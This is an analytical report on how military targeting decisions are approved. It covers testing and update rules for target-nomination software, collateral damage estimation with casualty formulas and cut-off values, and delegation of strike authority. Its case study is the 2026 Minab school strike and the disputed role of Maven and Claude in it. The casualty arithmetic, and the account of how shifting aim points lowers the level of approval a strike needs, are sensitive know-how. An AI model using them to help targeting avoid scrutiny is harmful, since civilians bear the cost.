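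The approver therefore needs to know how often the software flags ordinary houses (1 per cent in this example), how rare real targets are likely to be where the army will use it, and how large the trial was. Even if the software makes no mistakes in 100 independent test nominations, its true error rate could be almost 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, which would mean nearly 300 wrong nominations in 10,000.

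Testers can also find the conditions in which the software fails. It may do badly where families share phones, where the enemy leaves decoys, or where nobody has updated the building records for months. An approver can turn these findings into limits on use, for example by forbidding nominations based on phone data alone. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires combatant commanders to stay within the conditions of testing and approval. Stand-alone software needs an equivalent order, or commanders may not follow the limits.

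No trial can establish who will be inside a particular house on a particular night. When officials approve the software, the repair shop may not have opened yet, and they cannot know what military advantage a future strike would offer. Approving the system therefore cannot replace the later checks on each target and on proportionality. The major can look at the house but cannot work out the software's error rate from a single nomination, so the major needs the test results in a usable form.

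### When an update should reopen the approval

An approval rests on tests of a particular version in particular conditions. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it substantially outside what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially". Smaller changes after initial operational testing still require checks that critical safety features work.

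These triggers are a good starting point for decision-support software, but changes in data inputs and in the pace of human checking should also trigger a new review. The directive requires monitoring of changes in a weapon's data inputs but does not make them a separate reason for a new senior review, and it does not list changes in the pace of human checking. The last column of the table gives a suggested rule for software that nominates targets.

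| Change | New senior review of an approved autonomous weapon? | Suggested rule for nomination software |
|---|---|---|
| Minor repair to the program | Usually no, but safety checks apply | Repeat a standard set of tests |
| New or retrained model | Yes, if substantially different | Repeat the error-rate trials, and seek new approval if any serious type of error increases |
| New region or type of terrain | Yes, if substantially different | Run a local trial and seek new approval |
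| People instead of vehicles as targets | Yes, if outside the earlier approval | Seek new approval |
| New, lost or outdated data source | Not for that reason alone | Suspend the affected nominations until testers have checked them |
| Less time for officers to check each nomination | Not listed | Test the officers and software together at the new pace, then seek new approval |

Retraining can lower a system's overall error rate while making it worse in some cases. An update might reduce the rate from 10 to 8 per cent but mistake more clinics for barracks. Testers should therefore compare versions on each important type of building and include cases that earlier versions got wrong.

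Requiring three senior officials to meet over every repair could seriously delay corrections and leave a worse version in use. Instead, automated tests could clear most small changes within hours, and senior approval could be reserved for changes to the targets, the setting or the way people use the software. If the current version has a dangerous fault, the commander can stop using it while testers check the replacement.

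Updates will probably be frequent, because NSPM-11 orders the rapid purchase of the most advanced models from several suppliers. It also requires safeguards to prevent a company from making material changes to a system that American forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. The Pentagon could use that approval to require new test results before accepting each version. The software should attach its version number to every nomination. If the strike log records only the product's name, an investigator may be unable to tell whether anyone had approved the version that put the phone repairers' house on the list.

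## Approving the rules: who may authorise a strike

Political leaders and senior commanders, not the officials who approve targeting software, decide who may order a strike on a house the software nominates. They do so when they write the rules of engagement, often months before a particular strike. If the rules let a major approve attacks on suspected command posts, a general may never review the case of the phone repairers' house.

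The people who write the rules have time, legal advice and the results of earlier strikes, which the officer approving a strike may lack, but they do not see the individual targets. They have to decide in advance which strikes are risky enough to need a more senior approver. American forces have mostly measured that risk by expected civilian casualties.

### How strike authority passes down

The President or the Secretary of Defense can set limits on expected civilian harm for an operation and name who decides at each level. If they do not, the combatant commander, usually the four-star officer in charge of a region, can set the limits. These arrangements appear in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which a classified version has since replaced.

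Commanders can then delegate target engagement authority, usually with conditions on the type of target, the area and the expected harm. Under a hypothetical set of rules, a major may approve strikes on command posts in one district if analysts expect no civilian casualties. A brigadier general may approve strikes with up to five expected civilian casualties, and the Secretary of Defense decides on any with more.

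Two lists limit this authority. Places on the no-strike list, such as schools, hospitals and mosques, can lose their protection if the enemy uses them for military purposes, and the combatant commander or a designee may then approve an attack. The restricted target list covers valid military targets that forces may attack only in certain ways, and each entry includes who can approve the attack. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing released to the American Civil Liberties Union, puts ordinary housing and buildings of unknown function in the less sensitive of two no-strike categories. Under that classification, the phone repairers' house is protected until someone accepts the software's description of it.

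Coalition partners may have different rules on who can approve a strike. In Afghanistan, the nationality of the aircraft determined which rules applied, according to the Joint Staff, so two strikes on the same house could have needed different approvers. Software supplied by an ally can hide this difference. The Cove proposes five questions for legal advisers, including whether Australia's own rules authorise the strike, whatever standard the ally's tool reflects.

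### The five levels of a collateral damage estimate

Analysts first draw a hazard area around the target, within which a weapon would pose an unacceptable risk to civilians. If the area contains no civilians or civilian objects, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise, they move up a level and repeat the estimate with a more specific weapon and tighter restrictions.

| Level | What analysts check | What a "low" result allows |
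|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Whether the target is positively identified and permitted, and whether any protected object lies within range of almost any conventional American weapon | Attack without restrictions on the weapon |
| 2. General | Whether precision-guided weapons would keep the hazard area clear | Attack with a suitable guided weapon |
| 3. Weaponeering | Whether a particular warhead and fuze would do so | Attack with that combination |
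| 4. Refined | Whether burying the warhead, or detonating it inside the target, would protect nearby buildings | Attack with that fuze setting, and sometimes a recommended direction |
| 5. Casualty | How many civilian casualties to expect | Attack if the number is within the limit, sometimes only by day or by night |

For Levels 1 to 3, acceptable risk means less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound to an unprotected person standing in the open. Analysts estimate the number of casualties only at Level 5. They move to it if they cannot get a low result at the earlier levels, or if the target has special features, such as serving both military and civilian purposes ("dual use").

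The Level 5 formula is simple:

Casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

For guided weapons, the casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors and for buildings that reach into the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 for buildings that reach only into the outer half.

Suppose a block of flats stands beside a command post. It has 6,000 square feet of floor space, half of it in the hazard area, and reference tables give four people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day. With a casualty factor of 1, the estimate is 12 casualties at night and 3 by day. If the limit is 10, a local commander can approve a daytime attack. A night attack counts as "5 High" and needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated that power. If planners shift the aim point so that only the outer half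 of the hazard radius touches the block, the night estimate falls to 3 or fewer, and the local commander can approve that attack too.

Shifting the aim point may protect the residents, but the result also depends on the population table. If displaced families have doubled the number of people in the block, the true night figure is 24, not the 12 on the worksheet. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders never to treat the estimate as a precise count. It leaves out unpredictable passers-by, weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions. In dynamic targeting, an air controller or aircrew may make a quicker "field" estimate and report it verbally, which the Joint Chiefs' instruction calls a degraded form of the method.

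Misidentification is a larger problem. According to a footnote in the instruction, it causes most incidents of collateral damage. Analysts do not count people they take to be enemy soldiers, so the estimate for the phone repairers' house could be zero. That would leave the decision with the major, although a second, more senior check would be most useful in this kind of case.

If the file had mentioned the repair business, analysts might have treated the house as dual-use and estimated casualties inside it. Rules of engagement could guard against the same mistake by requiring a higher approver for weakly identified targets, such as those nominated on phone data alone, however low the casualty estimate.

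### The casualty cut-off value

The limit at Level 5 was called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV). Defense Daily traces its origin to the first night of the war in Afghanistan, 7 October 2001. Peter Gersten, who ran the cell operating Predator drones, recalls that a drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar with four people Gersten believed were bodyguards. After a military lawyer in Florida said nobody could prove that, the general in charge held fire, and Omar escaped.

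According to Gersten, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, met some months later to agree limits on civilian casualties in advance. If the limit was six and four people were present, a general could attack without arguing with the lawyers. Later limits varied widely, according to Defense Daily and Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016).

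| Operation | Reported limit |
|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 |
| Iraq, troop surge from 2007 | As high as 26 for some targets |
| Afghanistan, 2010 | 9 |
| Iraq and Syria, until late 2016 | 0 for most targets, but 10 or more in some areas by April 2016 |

The limits changed between these campaigns, although the law of proportionality did not, because commanders valued targets differently and governments varied in their willingness to accept civilian deaths. In Iraq and Syria, a limit could apply to a single city block for a few hours.

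Strikes could kill civilians even when the limit on civilian deaths was zero. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes one such strike at Hatra, in Iraq.

Going to a higher commander did not guarantee a second judgement either. Gersten later became a deputy commander in the campaign against the Islamic State (IS), and sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of about 15. Gersten told Defense Daily that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and never questioned the request. Gersten may have asked only when the case was strong, but a senior officer who relies entirely on the requester's description and always agrees gives only nominal approval.

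### When a number replaces the judgement

The cut-off value set who could approve a strike, not how much harm was lawful. An officer approving a strike below the cut-off still had to judge whether the strike was proportionate.

In practice, the limit can change how the officer thinks through anchoring, the tendency to judge later information by its distance from a number seen first. With a limit of ten, eight deaths can seem moderate, and an officer may stop looking for a way to reduce them to two. Yet the duty to take precautions requires the officer to keep looking while feasible options remain. In Gersten's story, the limit was partly meant to end arguments with lawyers, but someone might have used those arguments to question whether the strike was proportionate.

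Targeting software can strengthen this effect. An estimate on a screen looks more exact than the population table it is based on. Software can also sort hundreds of nominations by whether they fall below the limit, so an officer may see only the cases that already appear permissible. The major then has to compare two numbers, although the law requires a judgement about these civilians and this target.

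Defense Daily also reports doubts about the casualty estimates. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting in 2003, says his team used old Iraqi census figures and that the Pentagon did not check predicted deaths against actual ones. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, says that predicted and actual outcomes differ and that the military needs statistics to correct its tools. The Pentagon replied that such statistics were generally impractical because casualties have many causes. That would make them difficult to compile, but without them nobody can know whether strikes predicted to kill 3 people usually kill 3 or 15.

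The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, saying it was neither effective nor useful. Some advocates for civilians regretted this. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said a limit forces commanders to discuss acceptable harm before a campaign, and Chris Woods of the monitoring group Airwars said lower limits had produced better outcomes for civilians. Their argument is persuasive if the limit prompts closer scrutiny, but much weaker if strikes that fall under it get no further scrutiny. American analysts still estimate casualties, and an August 2026 training syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff includes the casualty worksheet. But the public cannot see which thresholds now determine who approves a strike.

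### Iraq and Syria, 2015 to 2017

Until autumn 2015, nearly all American strikes on IS that might endanger civilians needed approval from the four-star commander in Florida. The Pentagon then gave more of this authority to Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, the three-star commander of the campaign. Officials confirmed the change in April 2016, and Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016) reports that it was meant to speed up approvals. The riskiest missions still went to the White House for approval.

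MacFarland's successor, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, changed the rules again in a directive issued on 26 December 2016, during the battle for Mosul. CFJC Today's *US changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq*, an Associated Press report, quotes a coalition spokesman as saying that some troops could now call in strikes "without going through a strike cell". A battalion commander welcomed the greater flexibility, according to The Washington Times (2017). A month later The Washington Times went further and wrote that lower-level commanders could now authorise strikes themselves. The spokesman's words establish only that some troops could call for strikes without a strike cell, which is a different power from authorising them.

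On 17 March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers brought down a building in Mosul and killed more than 100 civilians sheltering inside. The US military's investigation concluded that the bomb had set off explosives planted by IS. The officer with target engagement authority, a brigadier general in Erbil, did not know the civilians were there. The investigator wrote that the general would otherwise have refused the strike. Townsend told Time that the decision took minutes and left no time for an independent check.

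American commanders denied that the new rules had caused civilian deaths, and the evidence for blaming the delegation is weak. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, so the general's superiors would have lacked the same information. Sending the request higher would have helped only if the delay had allowed someone to look again, or if a senior commander had found another drone or chosen a smaller weapon.

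### Strikes outside war zones, 2013 to 2025

American presidents have repeatedly moved the authority to approve counter-terrorism strikes in places such as Yemen and Somalia up and down the chain of command. President Obama's guidance of May 2013 required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured. Officials from several agencies reviewed each proposed target, and disagreements went to the president. PBS reports that strikes in Pakistan and Yemen fell sharply after the near-certainty standard took effect. The standard probably contributed, but the number of available targets and the war in Afghanistan were also changing.

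President Trump replaced the guidance in October 2017. Under his rules, the White House approved a general plan for each country, and commanders chose individual targets within it. President Biden suspended that system when he took office in January 2021. In October 2022 he adopted a policy that generally required the president's approval before a suspect could be targeted, with an exception for strikes in self-defence.

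Authority moved down again in Trump's second term. CBS News reported in February 2025 that the administration had lifted Biden's limits on air strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields, giving commanders more freedom to order them and widening the range of people they could target. That September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told generals and admirals that there would be no more "overbearing rules of engagement". The full text of the current rules is not public, so it is unclear how much expected civilian harm a commander may now accept without seeking approval.

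### The self-defence exception

Troops under fire cannot wait for a five-level estimate. The 2015 instruction therefore states that the method does not limit a commander's right of self-defence, provided the force used is no more than a decisive response requires. The exception covers both hostile acts and "demonstrated hostile intent", meaning the threat of imminent force. American standing rules from 2005 add that imminent does not necessarily mean immediate, so the exception can be read broadly.

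The New York Times reported in December 2021 that a secret American strike cell called Talon Anvil had exploited that leeway. The cell directed thousands of strikes against IS in Syria between 2014 and 2019. Former members and officials said it eventually labelled nearly every strike as self-defence, even when the target was miles from any fighting, because this allowed faster strikes with less oversight. The 2019 strike at Baghuz also went ahead as self-defence.

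If the allegations are right, each approval may have looked valid on paper, since the officer had authority to order defensive strikes. The alleged abuse was labelling other strikes as defensive. A commander reviewing one strike might not notice this, but would find it hard to miss in a monthly count showing that most strikes were labelled defensive and took place far from friendly troops. Whoever grants a self-defence exception should therefore require every strike record to include the distance to the nearest threatened unit, and have someone outside the cell check a sample of the records.

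### The Israeli order of October 2023

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, Israel's military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, according to a New York Times investigation published in December 2024. The order covered thousands of fighters and sites that Israel had not treated as priorities in earlier wars in Gaza. In those wars, officers could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, and only rarely ten or more. A daily limit of 500 endangered civilians reportedly followed on 8 October and lapsed two days later.

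The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had acted lawfully. A ceiling of 20 civilian deaths is not unlawful in itself if officers still weigh each attack. But it is hard to see how killing one junior fighter could often justify that many. Much depends on whether officers understood the number as a limit above which they needed approval or as permission to cause up to that many deaths.

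The order also shows that one approval of the rules can cover many strikes. A hundred strikes at the ceiling would put 2,000 civilians at risk, and the senior officers who set the ceiling would not have needed to see a single target file. Israel was using AI systems to help produce targets, which increased the number of decisions such a rule could apply to.

### For and against delegation

The usual argument for delegation is speed. IS fighters could leave a position before a request reached Florida and came back, and Gersten recalls that full discussions took hours. Tight rules can also protect the enemy. A retired officer told Military Times that American forces had identified seven IS headquarters buildings in Raqqa soon after bombing began in Syria, but left them standing because civilians lived too close. David Deptula, a retired general, argues in Defense Daily that such restraint prolongs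 a war and gives the enemy more time to commit atrocities. That harm is real, though much harder to measure than the deaths a particular bomb would cause.

Officers near the fighting may also know things that a distant general does not, such as which families have fled. This is the better argument for delegation, but it does not apply to every junior officer. A major in a planning cell sees the same software summary as the general would, so delegating the decision to the major saves time but adds no local knowledge.

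The Pentagon's law of war manual, as quoted by The Cipher Brief, makes the opposing case that senior commanders usually have "a more comprehensive understanding of the strategic and operational context", so they can better judge the value of an attack. They can also use their greater resources to take extra precautions. Both benefits depend on the senior commander asking questions and having time to act on the answers.

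Delegation can also add to the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Keeping every decision at the top does not solve this, because a general with 200 requests a day will approve them as hastily as the major did. It would be better to delegate routine strikes on well-identified military equipment and have senior officers concentrate on strikes that would hit homes, rely on weak identifications or have high casualty estimates.

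### What a commander who delegates still answers for

US Army regulations let commanders delegate authority to subordinates, but the commanders keep overall responsibility for what their command does. Criminal liability for a bad strike is narrower. A general faces it only for the general's own decisions or when the conditions for command responsibility are met.

The most direct of those decisions is the content of the rule. A commander who orders subordinates to attack every house that software flags, without checking, has ordered them to breach the duty to verify targets. Lawyers may disagree about whether someone who writes a general rule "plans or decides upon" each later attack. The argument that the rule's writer does so is strongest when the rule leaves the subordinate little to decide. If the rule only permits strikes within a limit and requires the subordinate to judge each one,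 more of the responsibility rests with the subordinate.

The commander is also accountable for choosing who may authorise strikes and for giving them what they need to do so properly, including training, footage, legal advice and enough time.

On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the government said was carrying drugs, and a second strike killed two survivors. Many lawyers dispute that the laws of war applied. The White House said that Hegseth had authorised Admiral Frank Bradley to conduct the strikes and that Bradley had acted within that authority. Hegseth said that he had watched the first strike but not the second, and that he supported Bradley's decision. An investigator would need the exact terms of the authorisation, because an order that covered survivors would implicate the person who gave it, while Bradley would be mainly responsible for the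 second strike if the order covered only the boat.

A written delegation should state who receives the authority to approve strikes, for which targets, on what evidence and until when. The expiry date gives the commander a fixed occasion to review the results, including any strikes that killed families in houses where the estimate of civilian harm was zero, before renewing the delegation.

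## Approving the target file: the Minab school strike

Whoever orders a strike relies on a target file that other people compiled, sometimes years earlier. If the file describes a school as part of a naval base, a general who reads it knows no more than a major would. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. According to press accounts of the military's inquiry, the target data had been wrong for years, and many people had had the chance to correct it.

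### How a target file is built and certified

The file on a fixed site usually starts with a database entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains a database of potential targets, each with a "basic encyclopedia" entry, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* The DIA also supplies "target coding", which classifies a building, for example as part of a military base. Officers at the regional headquarters (US Central Command, for Iran) use this data to produce target coordinates. If the data is old, they are expected to update it with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which provides and studies satellite pictures, The New York Times (2026) reported.

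The main database dates from the 1980s. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the database still depends heavily on manual entries and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Pentagon has never connected at least two other intelligence databases to the main database. During the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old.

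No single person certifies that a file is true. The DIA vouches for what the building is. Central Command's officers check that description and determine the coordinates, a military lawyer advises on whether the target as described is lawful, and the target validation authority accepts it onto a list. According to Albergotti's (2026) Semafor article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they commonly ask for a computer comparison of older and newer satellite images.

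Vetting by the intelligence agencies is optional, so a commander decides which files need it by reading them. A school recorded as an ordinary naval building does not look like a risky target. A rule requiring the agencies to vet every file whose newest image is older than a set limit would apply even when the description was wrong.

A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven AI programme, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counter-terrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find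 people to fill the jobs. A shortage of trained staff could help explain a missed check, but it is a better reason to strike fewer targets than to check each one less.

### The school and the naval base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and had once been part of the navy's base. Satellite images show that a fence went up between the school and the navy's buildings sometime from 2013 to 2016. The watchtowers near the school disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school also had a website or other online presence for years, according to Just Security, and Albergotti notes that a scan of Iranian business listings found it.

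In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the targeting database. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports that staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without updating the database. In a separate letter, Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target and asked what procedure analysts have for reporting such concerns.

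The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. An image from about 2019 should already have shown the fence and the entrances, so its age cannot be the whole explanation. Albergotti suggests that a reviewer might still have missed them because someone who sees only one picture of a walled compound beside a naval base has little reason to doubt the label, and the change is obvious only next to an older picture. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note evidently did see the change, so a trained person could notice it.

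### The morning of 28 February

The attack came on a Saturday, the start of the Iranian working week, between 10:00 and 10:45. Between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. The weapon was a Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile that American ships fire at fixed coordinates. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had eight munitions experts review footage of a missile hitting a building near the school.

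Accounts differ on the number of missiles. Just Security describes three hits on the school compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports two missiles. Newswav counts at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh that appears to have hit the school directly. The Associated Press (2026) reports "at least one" American missile.

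The number of missiles matters for assigning responsibility as well as for the historical record. If two or three arrived minutes apart, investigators need to know whether anyone saw the result of the first before the others hit. The crew may have programmed all of them in advance, in which case nobody reassessed the target between strikes.

Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182. Iranian officials reported at least 175 deaths. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Later American accounts put the number of children lower. The senators' letter cites about 120 children among at least 175 dead, while O'Connor's late November Newsweek article, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), cites 120 children among 156 dead. Bloomberg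 reported at least 123 children killed. Human Rights Watch (2026) compared lists of the reported victims with images of body bags and caskets and matched some of the names and ages, which supports the lists but does not establish the total.

### Warnings, speed and staff cuts

The platform American staff use to develop targets has built-in alerts for old intelligence. CNN reported on 7 July that senior commanders bypassed these alerts before the war. According to Common Dreams, three sources described messages telling senior officials that the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted". Two of them said the commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the opening of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) adds that analysts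 could not update all the information before the attacks began.

The Pentagon has not confirmed this account, which rests on anonymous sources. If it is right, the commanders knew that some files were out of date but did not necessarily know that one of them described a school. They could also have left the unchecked sites for later in the campaign instead of bypassing the alerts. A commander could object that surprise matters most on the first day, when ships are in port and crews are in barracks. That is a reason to check those targets first, but it hardly justifies hitting a separate building on the edge of the base based on an old label.

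American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, and O'Connor puts the total after a month at 13,000. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told Newsweek that reviewers had very little time to check that each target was legitimate. That concern applies strongly to moving targets but much less to Minab, because the building had been on file for years and, as the senators point out, the administration spent weeks planning the war. At one hour per file, 42 analysts working 12-hour shifts could recheck 1,000 fixed targets in the last two days before an attack. The New York Times reports that the intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional commands, though only some would be free for this work.

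The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians. A 2019 law directed the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties, and under President Biden it created a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme. The programme's teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military, compiled no-strike lists that included schools, and suggested smaller weapons. Hegseth cut these teams by 90 per cent, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026).

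The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the programme in May 2026. According to a letter to Hegseth from members of Congress led by Crow and Warren, the review found that hiring delays and a lack of guidance from senior leaders had slowed the programme, although the department had mostly completed 7 of its 11 objectives. Nobody has shown that a full team would have examined the Minab file. But such a team would have had a better chance than most reviewers of recognising the school, because people who compile a list of schools start from civilian records instead of the DIA's coding.

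### Why repeated approvals fail together

Several people approved the Minab file, and staff reviewed it repeatedly over the years, but this may have added very little protection. Suppose, for illustration, that three people check every target file and each misses 20 per cent of the errors. If their misses are unrelated, 0.8 per cent of errors (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) survive all three checks. If all three read the same wrong entries and miss the same errors, 20 per cent survive, the same as with one checker.

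The table applies this to 1,000 files, 50 of which describe the wrong thing.

| Who checks | Share of errors that pass | Wrong files approved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 10 |
| Three people reading the same entry | 20% | 10 |
| Two people reading the same entry, one using a separate source | 4% | 2 |
| Three people, each using a separate source | 0.8% | 0.4 |

Giving one of the three checkers a separate source removes eight of the ten wrong files, while adding a fourth checker who reads the same entry removes none. Partial independence helps less than it might seem. If the checkers have separate sources for half of the errors and share one for the other half, 10.4 per cent of errors pass, nearly all of them from the shared half.

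Even 20 per cent may be too optimistic for a shared source, because that figure depends on the entry containing some clue. If an entry gives only coordinates and the words "naval facility", a checker who compares the folder with the entry will find that they agree and will pass every such error.

Just Security points out that American doctrine places a military lawyer at each level of the targeting process, but that a review based on the DIA's outdated classification would not have exposed the error at Minab. Each revalidation could even have made matters worse, since recent review dates make a file look more trustworthy. People also check less carefully when they believe somebody else already has. For example, before American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, military planners assumed that the intelligence agency had verified the site.

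Separate sources on the school were easy to obtain, including the 2019 note, recent commercial satellite pictures, online maps and the business listings. An approval form could therefore require each reviewer to name the source they consulted and its date, which would be more useful than another signature. The software could count two reviews as one if both rest on the same database entry.

### Conflicting accounts of AI's part

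The Pentagon's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It also uses Anthropic's language model, Claude, to scan and summarise documents. Soon after the strike, many people suspected that this software was at fault. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to human mistakes. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, agreed. They thought the base had been on a target list that people had built over decades, and that the military at the time used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets.

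In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) places responsibility with the institution too. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear, but also attributes to Central Command a preliminary assessment that the school had been on "an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision".

In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary, investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, published on the French technology site Developpez.com, also lists excessive use of Maven among several contributing factors. The headlines of both summaries present AI as the cause, which the list of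 factors does not support.

Palantir denies fault. The head of its British business has argued that militaries decide how to use such tools, according to MyJoyOnline. The company is right that commanders set the pace and can insist on further checks, but that leaves open whether the software displayed the age of the data clearly or made alerts too easy to dismiss.

The March and September accounts mostly answer different questions, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. In March, the officials explained how the school came to have a military label, and the fence and the 2019 note both date from long before the war. The September findings also concern why nobody removed the label in time. An officer may have treated a target's appearance in Maven as fresh confirmation, when the software was only repeating the DIA's entry. Just Security raises this possibility, warning that such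 a system can give an old error "a false aura of analytical confidence". In terms of the three checkers, Maven would then have been another check that relied on the same source.

It is unclear how much of the target selection the software did. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Both descriptions could fit a system that mainly ranks sites from an existing list. If Maven only moved the base up that list, the wrong label came from people. If it proposed the school as a separate target, whoever accepted the proposal had a further duty to check it.

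The same kind of software might have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that software comparing satellite images more closely, or a simple internet search, could have revealed the school. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare the database with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This would add a separate source, as long as the software did not take its labels from the old database. Commanders would still have to act on the result, and they reportedly bypassed the alerts they already had. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, so they do not get them.

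### Who could be liable

The naval base was a lawful target, but the school was not. Just Security finds it difficult to reconcile the use of data that was years out of date with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, because the site did not move and unclassified satellite images showed that it had become a school. On this analysis, failing to check was itself a breach of international humanitarian law, separate from hitting the school. Commanders who had been warned that their data needed rechecking would also struggle to show the reasonable, good-faith belief that the United States accepts as a defence.

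A war crime is much harder to establish. On the facts available in March, nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known the building was a school, so Just Security concludes that the strike falls well short of an intentional attack on civilians. The US war crimes statute covers civilian officials as well as soldiers, but it deals with murder and intentional injury, and it excludes collateral damage.

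Truthdig's *Release the Minab Report*, an opinion article, notes that the missiles left a clinic in the same complex untouched. It argues that the planners either took care to spare a new clinic but carelessly destroyed an old school, or hit the school on purpose. The clinic's survival is weak evidence of intent. According to Newswav, its wall went up between 2022 and 2024, so it may have had a newer entry in the database, or nobody may ever have listed it as a target. A newer entry would be damaging in another way, because it would mean that staff had updated part of the site's records and overlooked the school.

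CNN's report on the alerts strengthens the case for dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the American military code. The offence better fits a uniformed commander who had a duty to act on a warning but dismissed it to save time than an officer who never knew the data was old. The commander would probably argue that the rules allowed an override. If they did, responsibility shifts towards whoever wrote a rule that let someone dismiss an alert without giving a reason.

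The alerts are weaker support for a charge of command responsibility. Just Security thought such a charge unlikely unless commanders had specific warning of the misclassification, and an alert about old data is not that specific. Just Security applied the stricter test for civilian superiors, but even the test for military commanders requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and no public evidence shows that one did.

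### The unreleased report

According to ProPublica, President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran had carried out the strike, but Hegseth, standing next to him, said only that the matter was under investigation. Four days later, The New York Times reported that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible.

American forces normally assess a strike in stages. Staff completed the first two for Minab within a week, and these indicated that the United States had hit the school, according to Cohen. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. By early July, nobody had ordered this stage, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a prominent strike. Central Command also gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with service members.

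An American official told Cohen that a separate inquiry had replaced the third stage because the investigators had to come from outside the organisations involved in the strike. Stopping the DIA from judging its own data is reasonable, but Cohen's sources said that both reviews could have run at the same time, and that the lessons could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. One source suspected a political motive. A DIA assessment in 2025 had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

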